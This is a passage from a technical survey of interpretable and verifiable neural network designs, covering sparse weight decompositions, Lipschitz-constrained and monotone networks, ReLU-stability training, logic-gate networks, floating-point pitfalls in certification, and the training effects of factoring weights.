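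The largest model Yan and colleagues tested was Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices, and the accumulated errors brought the loss to 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens of text, while training the sparse model from scratch used 2.9 billion. However, they fine-tuned the entries to predict text, not to match GPT-2, so the result is partly a new model.

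When they replaced a single matrix, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a variant of VPD on all four tasks. They couldn't include the original VPD because it didn't reproduce the matrix's behaviour well enough. They also warn that the units aren't unique, since a different text sample, sparsity level or starting point can produce different ones. A "number" unit found in one factorization therefore may not appear in another.

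### A new model or an approximate one

| | Sparse training | VPD | Sparse weight decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person reads | the weights of a new model | pieces of the original weights | an approximation of the original weights |
| Main cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model | training the pieces and the network that selects them | a small sample of text, plus fine-tuning for a whole model |
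| Largest case | tens of millions of non-zero weights | 67 million parameters | one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, or all 48 in GPT-2 Small |
| Error left | none in the weights, but pruning adds some | 0.01 to 0.31 nats, and far more in the worst case | a loss of 3.90 for all of GPT-2 Small, or 3.44 after fine-tuning |

Sparse training makes sense for a developer who can use the sparse model itself. People then read the same weights that produce the output, and any property they prove about those weights holds for the deployed system. Because sparse training takes 100 times the compute, few developers will want to train a general-purpose language model this way, although it may be practical for a small controller.

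Decomposition is the only option for someone who has to check a model that is already in use. VPD is more careful because it tests its pieces against worst-case removal, while sparse weight decomposition needs much less compute. As with sparse autoencoders, neither method has a bound on its error over all inputs, so a proof about the selected pieces wouldn't apply to the original model. VPD's worst-case search varies only which pieces to remove, and it measures the damage on ordinary text rather than worst-case inputs.

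### From closing quotes to complex behaviour

In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post about the sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, such as those for the "high-level goals and principles" behind important decisions. Such circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely become harder to isolate as the tasks get slightly more complex. The parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the task uses. For bracket counting, six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think someone could find the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that the bracket circuit would be difficult to find this way.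 An auditor looking for hidden goals usually doesn't know the task in advance.

The tasks are also unusually easy to specify, because each has two possible answers and the inputs differ in only one relevant respect. Nobody has a comparable set of prompts that isolates a goal. Pruning on an imperfect set could produce a circuit like Drori's, which fits the examples but fails when both names have the same gender.

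It is also unclear how much the 16-fold difference in size will matter for larger models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary feedforward neurons in dense language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. They didn't compare their circuits with those of weight-sparse models, but their result suggests that dense models may be less tangled than Gao's comparison implies.

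Gao and colleagues propose training a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in dense models. At the current ratio, the GPT-3-level sparse model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same ability. They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. They concede that even under optimistic assumptions the circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that capable models may work in ways that have no simple description.

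Size will be a poor measure of success for these larger circuits, since the circuit for Drori's nonsense task was small too. A better test is to use an explanation of the circuit to predict a mistake on new inputs and then look for it in the full model, as researchers did successfully with the bracket circuit.

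## Weights and activations constrained for formal proof

Researchers build sparse circuits and weight components for people to read. A proof tool can work with unreadable weights, but it slows down when many ReLUs can switch on or off within the set of inputs it has to check. Designers can make verification easier by choosing weights that guarantee a property, or by training the network so that fewer ReLUs can switch within that set.

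### Case splits

In this example, each input to the XOR network f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) can vary by up to 0.3. Around (1, 0), x1 − x2 stays between 0.4 and 1.6. The first ReLU is always on and the second is always off, so both are stable, and a verifier can replace f with x1 − x2. Around (0.5, 0.5), x1 − x2 ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, so both ReLUs are unstable, and the verifier must consider the on and off cases for each.

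Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and standard software can check it. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of combinations to check, so 20 of them give up to 1,048,576. Stable ReLUs add no combinations. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

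Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that they showed how to translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a network.

Verifiers avoid many splits by first computing bounds. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is relu(x + 2) + relu(2 − x). The first ReLU receives a value between 2 and 3 and the second a value between 1 and 2, so both are stable because they are always on. Adding the two ranges puts the output between 3 and 5, but the x terms cancel in (x + 2) + (2 − x), so the output is exactly 4. Bounds that keep track of x, like the linear ones in α,β-CROWN, account for this cancellation. If the bounds prove the property, the verifier doesn't split. Otherwise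 it splits one ReLU, recomputes the bounds for each case and drops the cases it can settle.

### Orthogonal weights and the Cayley map

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1, and the proof needs no case splits. The constant is hard to find, but multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value. In the XOR network, the first matrix has a constant of 2 and the output weights have a constant of √2, so the bound is about 2.83. The true constant is √2, or about 1.41, because f is |x1 − x2|. The bound is already twice the true constant with two layers, and such errors multiply in a deep network.

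Orthogonal matrices largely avoid this. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, which means it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. All its singular values are 1, so the bound stays at 1 however many layers the network has.

Ordinary training would soon make such a matrix non-orthogonal. The Cayley map, which Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied to image classifiers in 2021, solves this with a constrained parametrization. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix θ, from which we compute A = θ − θᵀ. This A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The layer then uses

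Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The inverse always exists. If (I + A)v = 0 for some vector v, then Av = −v, so vᵀAv = −‖v‖². But vᵀAv is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, which is −vᵀAv. Therefore vᵀAv = 0, which means v = 0.

To check that Q is orthogonal, transpose it and multiply:

Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The two middle factors can swap places, because their product is I − A² in either order. Each is then next to its inverse, so the whole product equals I.

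A 2 × 2 skew-symmetric matrix has only one free number, a:

```
A =   0    a        Q =     1      1 - a²    -2a
     -a    0             ------ ·
                         1 + a²    2a      1 - a²

a = 0.5 gives       Q =   0.6   -0.8
                          0.8    0.6
```

This Q sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Every real value of a gives a rotation, so gradient descent can update a without constraints. The map can't produce reflections, such as swapping the two inputs.

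*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares such parametrizations with two alternatives. One is to add a penalty for weights that aren't orthogonal, but training then makes them only approximately orthogonal, so a strict bound of 1 no longer holds. The other is to have the optimizer move the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices. It still has to map each update back onto that set, but the network uses the resulting weights directly, so training doesn't have to compute gradients through a map like Cayley's.

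Orthogonal layers work poorly with ReLUs, which discard negative values. For example, a network can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), but its two weight matrices each have a largest singular value of √2. Scaling both matrices to bring that value down to 1 reduces the output to |x|/2. Sorting pairs of hidden values instead of applying ReLUs avoids this loss. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|.

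Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also help. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with these connections can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set of inputs. They know of no such result for several outputs, which most classifiers have.

Weights that aren't orthogonal need a tighter bound than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A semidefinite program, which is an optimization problem over matrices, can provide one by considering all layers together. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) re-parametrize the network to make this constraint convex, and so easier to optimize under. Because the full program is too large for big networks, they replace it with layer-by-layer conditions on random low-dimensional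 subspaces. They report competitive accuracy and much better bounds. But a matrix condition that holds on a subspace can fail outside it, so anyone who needs a strict certificate should recompute the bound for the trained network.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives its top label a score that is m higher than the runner-up's. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole list of scores by at most r. The difference between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each changes by r/√2, the list has moved by r and the difference has changed by √2·r. The label therefore can't change while √2·r is less than m, so the certified radius is

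m / √2

A margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.35. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, whereas a complete verifier may have to search millions of cases.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown or large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero if the image moves by about 0.07 in the worst direction. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified robustness radius of about 0.24.

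Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. A common radius for small photographs is 36/255, or about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. A change of this size could shift one value by 36 levels, or every value by about two thirds of a level.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare several generations of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The models in the last two rows were also trained on images from a generative model.

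| Model | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, with generated images | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
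| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

A newer, larger version of the Cayley network, trained with generated images, certifies 16 points more than the original at the smaller radius. LipNeXt adds only four more points, with 7.5 times as many parameters. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from data, size and training methods rather than better ways to constrain the weights. But the gains from adding data diminish. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

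AOL certifies more images at the larger radius than any other model without generated images but has the lowest ordinary accuracy, a trade-off that designers can adjust.

On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, labels 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but BRONet certified 40.7% with only 86 million parameters, though it also trained on generated images, which LipNeXt did not use here. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an older model with 51 million parameters. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers label well over 80% of images correctly, so the constraint still lowers accuracy a lot.

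Hu and colleagues made training much faster for a given model size. One pass through ImageNet takes the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while BRONet, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, takes 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices directly and mixes neighbouring image positions by shifting values from one to the next, so it needs neither the Cayley map nor the Fourier transforms that BRONet uses.

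Randomized smoothing gives a similar certificate without constraining any weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote on the label. The noise makes the vote shares change smoothly as the input changes, for any network. However, each prediction requires running the network many times, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Transformers without a useful bound

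Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies values from the input by attention weights that also depend on the input. Consider a head with one internal dimension, whose matrices all equal 1, and two tokens with values x and t. For the second token, the head outputs an average of x and t, weighted by a softmax over the scores t·x and t². At t = 0, the output changes x²/4 + 1/2 times as fast as t. That factor is 25.5 when x is 10 and about 2,500 when x is 100, so no constant bounds it for every x.

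In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and constrained every weight matrix throughout training. They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 10^264 | 39.4% |

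A bound of 10^264 is useless for certification because, with an ordinary margin, the certified radius would be far smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic (about 10^−45). The model's real sensitivity is probably much lower, since its largest activation on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But this is evidence about typical inputs, and a certificate has to cover the worst ones.

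Smaller networks lost less accuracy under the constraint. On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple fully connected networks that were both about 45% accurate, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

A certificate for text also needs a suitable measure of distance, because a small change to a token's vector usually doesn't correspond to any other word. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that instead counts edits to the text and certifies that up to a certain number of them can't change a classifier's answer. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

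### Monotone networks

A hospital may want a guarantee that predicted risk never falls when a patient's age rises and everything else stays the same. A designer can provide this by writing every weight as exp(v), as in the first section, and using activation functions that never decrease as their input increases. Raising an input then can't lower any layer's outputs, so it can't lower the predicted risk.

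Two runs of the network then give the exact output range without case splits, as with a KAN whose curves only rise. If age lies between 60 and 70 and blood pressure between 120 and 140, the lowest possible risk is at (60, 120) and the highest at (70, 140).

With ReLUs, however, positive weights allow only convex functions, as in the first section. Adding layers doesn't help, because the ReLU of a convex function is also convex. Suppose risk should be 0 at x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 1, and stay at 1 after that. A convex function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 must be at least 2 at x = 2, so this network can't level off.

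The repair is to give some units a mirrored ReLU, −relu(−z), which also never falls but is concave (it bends the other way). The levelling-off curve is then

1 − relu(1 − x)

for x of 0 or more. Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana proposed such a mixture in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), along with some units whose output has an upper and a lower limit. S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid also avoid the convexity problem, but they flatten out for large inputs, which slows training in deep networks.

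Risk may be high when blood pressure is either very low or very high, so the designer can leave the first-layer weights on blood pressure free. The guarantee for age still holds if all other weights are positive. The guarantee applies to patients who differ only in age, so a 70-year-old can still have a lower predicted risk than a 60-year-old with worse blood pressure.

### Models that run over time

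A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so a small error can grow with every step. A recurrent network is contracting if two runs with the same inputs but different starting states always move closer together. One way to guarantee this is the update

h_new = tanh(ρQh + Vx + b)

where Q comes from the Cayley map and ρ is a number below 1. Q preserves the distance between two states, ρ shrinks it, and tanh can't increase it. After t steps, the distance is at most ρ^t times what it was. With ρ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the original difference remains after 50 steps.

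The same stability guarantee limits memory, because the effect of an early input also fades. In binary addition, a carry can pass through any number of digits before it affects the answer. A contracting network would eventually lose the carry, so it can't add long numbers.

Requiring the ordinary distance between states to shrink also excludes many stable systems whose states first move apart and then come together. Recurrent equilibrium networks, from Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, learn a weighted distance along with the model, and every setting of their free parameters gives a network that contracts in that distance. Brau and colleagues describe a related use in audio software, where a network imitates part of an electronic circuit. The simulation repeats a calculation until it converges, and a Lipschitz bound guarantees that it will.

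Contraction compares two runs, whereas a Lyapunov function shows that a single run approaches a target state. It assigns each state a value V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V always falls fast enough as the system moves, the system must settle at the target. In *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2019), Zico Kolter and Gaurav Manek learn V together with the motion. A network proposes a velocity p(x) for each state x, and the model corrects it:

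velocity = p(x) − ∇V(x) · relu(∇V(x)·p(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

The correction changes the proposed velocity just enough to make V fall at a rate of at least αV. Suppose V(x) = x², α = 1 and the target is at 0. At x = 2, the network proposes a velocity of 2, which points away from the target. The gradient ∇V is 4, so the ReLU receives 4 × 2 + 4 = 12. The correction is 4 × 12/16 = 3, and subtracting it gives a velocity of −1, towards the target. V then changes at a rate of 4 × (−1) = −4, which equals −αV.

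Kolter and Manek build V from a convex network with positive weights so that it has no other low point where the system could get stuck. Convexity limits monotone networks, but it is useful here. However, their model can't represent a system that drifts away or circles forever, and the proof applies to the model, not to a physical system that behaves differently.

A computer also moves the state in finite steps, whereas the proof assumes continuous motion. In the example, the corrected velocity is −x/2 everywhere. A step of length 5 takes x = 2 to 2 − 5 = −3, which is further from the target, and the next step takes it to 4.5.

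### Training for stable ReLUs

Many networks can't have their property built in, because a designer would need a suitable formula for the weights. Training can still make them easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value each ReLU receives when the input varies, and added a penalty to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If the bounds are −1 and 2, the ReLU is unstable and the penalty is 0.76. If they are 1 and 2, it is stable and the penalty is −0.995. Training therefore moves the bounds to the same side of zero.

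They tested this on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds a measure to those in the row above.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on deliberately altered images) | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Sparse weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
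| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The time limit was an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. The times exclude setup, which takes 4 to 10 seconds per problem in the last two rows, so the penalty saves much less of the total time than the last column suggests.

The penalty let the verifier finish more of its proofs but didn't make this network noticeably harder to attack. Accuracy under a strong attack was 95.13% with the penalty and 95.12% without it. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the penalty was less robust in practice, even though the verifier could prove more images robust. With changes of up to 8/255, the proved share rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8% and ordinary accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%.

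Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, point out that Xiao's penalty depends on bounds for one size of input change, so its benefit can disappear when a verifier checks a different size. For each training input, they instead search for the nearby input that most changes the network's internal values, and train the network to keep those values similar for both inputs. They report that this makes verification up to 450% faster and preserves accuracy on networks with 0.16 to 2.4 million parameters.

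They measure similarity by the angle between the two lists of values in a layer, which doesn't count the ReLUs that switch. The lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1, although the second ReLU is on in one and off in the other. The method also uses one nearby input at a time, so the verifier still has to prove which ReLUs are stable.

### Reducing the network for the verifier

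Pruning weights or ReLUs changes what the network computes, so its developer has to deploy the pruned version. Another option is to keep the original network and verify a smaller one whose possible outputs include all of the original's. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes hidden units with similar bounds and replaces their effect on the next layer with a range.

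Suppose two units always output between 0.9 and 1.1 for the inputs in question, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The verifier can delete both units and add the range from 0.7 to 1.3 to the next layer's bias. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original's output, so if the whole range satisfies the property, the original does too. If the smaller network seems to violate the property, the verifier tests the input that caused the violation on the original. If the original satisfies the property on that input, the verifier restores some of the units and tries again.

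This approximation has a worst-case error bound over the whole set of inputs, which the sparse factors and weight components in the previous section lack. It doesn't help anyone understand the network, because it merges units by their ranges rather than their roles.

Elboher and colleagues also want the verifier to output a proof that an independent program can check, because verifiers can have bugs. Such a proof records every case split and can grow exponentially. They propose proving the property for the smaller network and adding a separate proof that the smaller network covers the original. They expect this to shorten proofs but haven't yet tested it.

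### Logic gates and truth tables

A logic-gate network has no weights after training. Each unit applies one of the 16 logic functions of two binary inputs, such as AND or OR. Computing XOR takes one gate, compared with two ReLU units.

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Felix Petersen and colleagues, 2022) replaces logic gates, which have no gradients, with smooth formulas during training. AND becomes a·b, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit computes a weighted mixture of the formulas for all 16 two-input gates. Training adjusts the weights, and afterward each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The connections between units are random and stay fixed.

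A verifier can pass the resulting circuit directly to a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true. *Logic Gate Neural Networks Are Good for Verification* (Fabian Kresse and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to check robustness and fairness. Finding such an input for an arbitrary circuit is NP-complete, so the worst case remains hard. But SAT solvers benefit from decades of engineering, and a circuit of gates involves no rounding.

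Truth-table networks use larger units that each take only a few binary inputs. A unit with nine inputs has a table of 512 rows, which a computer can list completely and convert into a logical formula. This makes each unit easy to check, but the behaviour of the whole network still depends on how thousands of tables combine.

Both designs have to turn their inputs into bits, which discards information. In 2024, a convolutional logic-gate network from Petersen's group reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. That is close to the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, but it is ordinary accuracy, with no certificate.

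### Properties that the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stated property. A robustness certificate, for example, guarantees that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain radius of an image. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover inputs outside that radius.

Properties about a whole task are often narrower than they sound. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, a network that takes five measurements and chooses one of five pieces of advice to help pilots avoid other aircraft. One of its properties is that the network won't output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this doesn't show that the network advises the right turn, or that the sensors measure the other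 aircraft's position correctly. The rule checks over concepts had the same limit, since they depended on the encoder recognising a red light.

Users can make mistakes even in writing down the property they want to prove. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard format for verification problems needs a couple of thousand lines to express one robustness property of a digit classifier, and neither this format nor the usual format for storing networks has a formally defined meaning. A tool can therefore prove a different statement from the one its user intended.

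### Proofs over real numbers

Most proofs about networks treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

Rounding can break a property that holds by construction. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x, so it is a natural choice for a monotone network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show that its 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A drop this small is usually harmless, but the program is no longer guaranteed to be monotone, and an attacker who knows about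 the rounding may find inputs where such errors add up.

Mistakes in the certifying software can do more damage. Many Lipschitz certifiers estimate a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate is too low until it converges. If the singular values are 2 and 1, a poor starting vector can give a first estimate of 1.44. Dividing the margin by 1.44 instead of 2 makes the certified radius 39% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, so that stopping early gives a smaller but still valid radius.

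They also describe a 2025 project in which researchers used the verification language Dafny to build a certifier with a machine-checked proof, and in the process found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo's code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius.

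One remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

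A verifier can also account for some rounding by proving the property for every network whose weights lie within a small range of the stored ones. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) did this for a digit classifier. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2% of the layer's range, about the error from storing them in 8 bits, the tool proved that the label would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The tests varied one layer at a time because varying several layers, or wide ones, makes the calculation much slower. The method covers errors in the stored weights but doesn't yet model the fixed-point arithmetic of a network that also computes in 8 bits.

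## Where the costs come from and how they are measured

Linear concept bottlenecks, 1-Lipschitz classifiers and sparse transformers are usually less accurate than ordinary networks, but for different reasons. The exposed quantities may lack information that the answer depends on, in which case a designer can add concepts. The model may have the information but belong to a function class that is too small to use it, in which case the designer can allow a richer predictor. Or the class may contain the right function but training doesn't find it, in which case the designer can change the training method.

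### Separating the causes in one model

A researcher can separate these causes in a concept bottleneck by training several predictors for the same task. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Predictor | Input | Accuracy | Drop | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | image | 94% | | |
| Unrestricted network | the model's rounded concept values | 88% | 6 | missing information |
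| Best readable predictor anyone can find | the same values | 85% | 3 | smaller function class |
| Readable predictor as trained | the same values | 79% | 6 | harder optimization |

The first drop appears when the concepts fail the condition I(Y; X | C) = 0 from Barbiero and colleagues, meaning that the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack. Rounding the concept values limits the information that can leak through them. If accuracy in the second row rises when human concept labels replace the encoder's predictions, the encoder's mistakes may explain part of the drop.

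The third row allows any search method, including exhaustive search and rules written by hand. The search gives only a lower bound on how well the class can perform, so a better predictor found later would move points from "smaller function class" to "harder optimization". Only a proof can settle how the points are divided, such as the proof that a linear predictor gets at most three of XOR's four rows right. The unrestricted networks also need tuning, because they may be badly trained too.

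Debot and Marra's experiments show all three causes. The concepts for faces lack information, a linear predictor is too weak to add digits, and the concept memory reasoner didn't learn suitable rules for the sum until the researchers supplied some from a decision tree. We could attribute the whole gain from those rules to training only if both versions also had rulebooks of the same size.

### Splitting a weight into two factors

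Replacing a weight w with a product u·v doesn't change the function class, because every number is a product of two others. It does change training. Let L′(w) be the slope of the loss. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, an ordinary weight moves at the rate −L′(w). The two factors move at the rates

du/dt = −v · L′(w), dv/dt = −u · L′(w)

and by the product rule their product moves at the rate

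dw/dt = v · du/dt + u · dv/dt = −(u² + v²) · L′(w)

Small factors therefore make a weight learn slowly. The quantity λ = u² − v² never changes during training, because its rate of change is −2uv·L′(w) + 2uv·L′(w) = 0. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the multiplier u² + v² equals

√(λ² + 4w²)

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) derive this multiplier in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* as a special case of a formula that also covers other optimizers. If the two factors start equal in size, λ is 0 and the multiplier is 2|w|. The next table shows how long a weight takes to reach 0.5 when the loss is (w − 1)²/2.

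| Starting weight | Time, ordinary weight | Time, two equal factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 2.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

If both factors of a weight are exactly zero, neither receives a gradient and the weight can't move, whereas an ordinary weight at zero would move. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The positive weights w = exp(v) from the first section have a similar problem. They change at a rate of −w² · L′(w), so a weight of 0.01 moves 10,000 times more slowly than an unconstrained one.

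Not every restriction makes training harder. On Berner and colleagues' restricted set of two-layer ReLU networks, described in the first section, every local minimum over the parameters is also a local minimum over the functions the networks can compute. They point out that this need not hold for ReLU networks in general.

The multiplier also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice for training language models, behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Both factors then move at the same speed, and the multiplier for equal factors is 2√|w| instead of 2|w|. At w = 0.0001, that is 0.02 instead of 0.0002.

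Jacobs and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small batches of data.

| Network and task | SGD, small steps | SGD, tuned steps | Adam, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 1.2% | 62.1% | 80.5% |
| ViT-large, flowers | 1.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

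Each row uses a single function class, so someone who tried only the first setting could mistake a training failure for a lack of capacity. The table is weaker evidence that saddles cause the failure, because very small steps are slow even without saddles, and Adam rescales its gradients, so a small step size has a different effect in each optimizer.

### A smooth penalty that produces zeros

Weight decay is a common training penalty on the squares of the weights. Applied to the two factors, it becomes

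(u² + v²)/2 = |w| + (|u| − |v|)²/2

The last term is zero when the factors are equal in size, so the smallest penalty for representing w is |w|. For w = 0.36, the factors 0.6 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.36, while 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.485.

A penalty on |w| tends to make weights exactly zero because it pushes equally hard on large and small weights, whereas the push from a penalty of w²/2 fades as w approaches zero. Suppose the loss is (w − a)²/2 and each penalty is multiplied by 0.2. If a is 1, the best weight is 0.83 with the squared penalty and 0.8 with the absolute one. If a is 0.1, the squared penalty gives 0.083 and the absolute one gives exactly 0.

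Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deep Weight Factorization* that, in any network, the factored problem with squared penalties has the same local and global minima as the original problem with a penalty on |w|. With D factors, the equivalent penalty is |w|^(2/D), which favours zeros more strongly as D grows.

Training still gives different results on the two versions. SGD handles |w| poorly because the slope of |w| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so the weight oscillates around zero instead of settling there. Re-parametrization made optimization easier in a small network that Kolb and colleagues trained to classify clothing images. At 80% accuracy, the direct penalty needed twice as many weights as the two-factor version and three times as many as the three-factor version, even with small weights pruned afterwards.

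Writing each weight as a product of factors also introduced new ways for training to fail. Four factors of about 0.1 multiply to about 0.0001, so standard starting values leave many weights too small to train. Kolb and colleagues match the variance of the products to that of ordinary weights and also exclude extreme starting values, because matching the variance alone leaves most products close to zero and a few very large. Small learning rates gave accurate networks that weren't sparse, and using more than four factors brought no further benefit. The extra computation was negligible at typical batch sizes.

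The equivalence with |w| also depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. Jacobs and colleagues show that for sign-based updates with two factors, this acts like a |w|^1.5 penalty, which also pushes weights toward zero less strongly as they get smaller. A developer who switches to AdamW may therefore lose the sparsity the factors were meant to produce.

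### Implicit bias

Factoring can favour sparse solutions even without a penalty. Suppose the only training data is the equation 2·w1 + w2 = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. The one with the smallest |w1| + |w2| is (1, 0). Gradient flow ends at these solutions:

| Training | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, starting at 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two equal factors, both weights starting at 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
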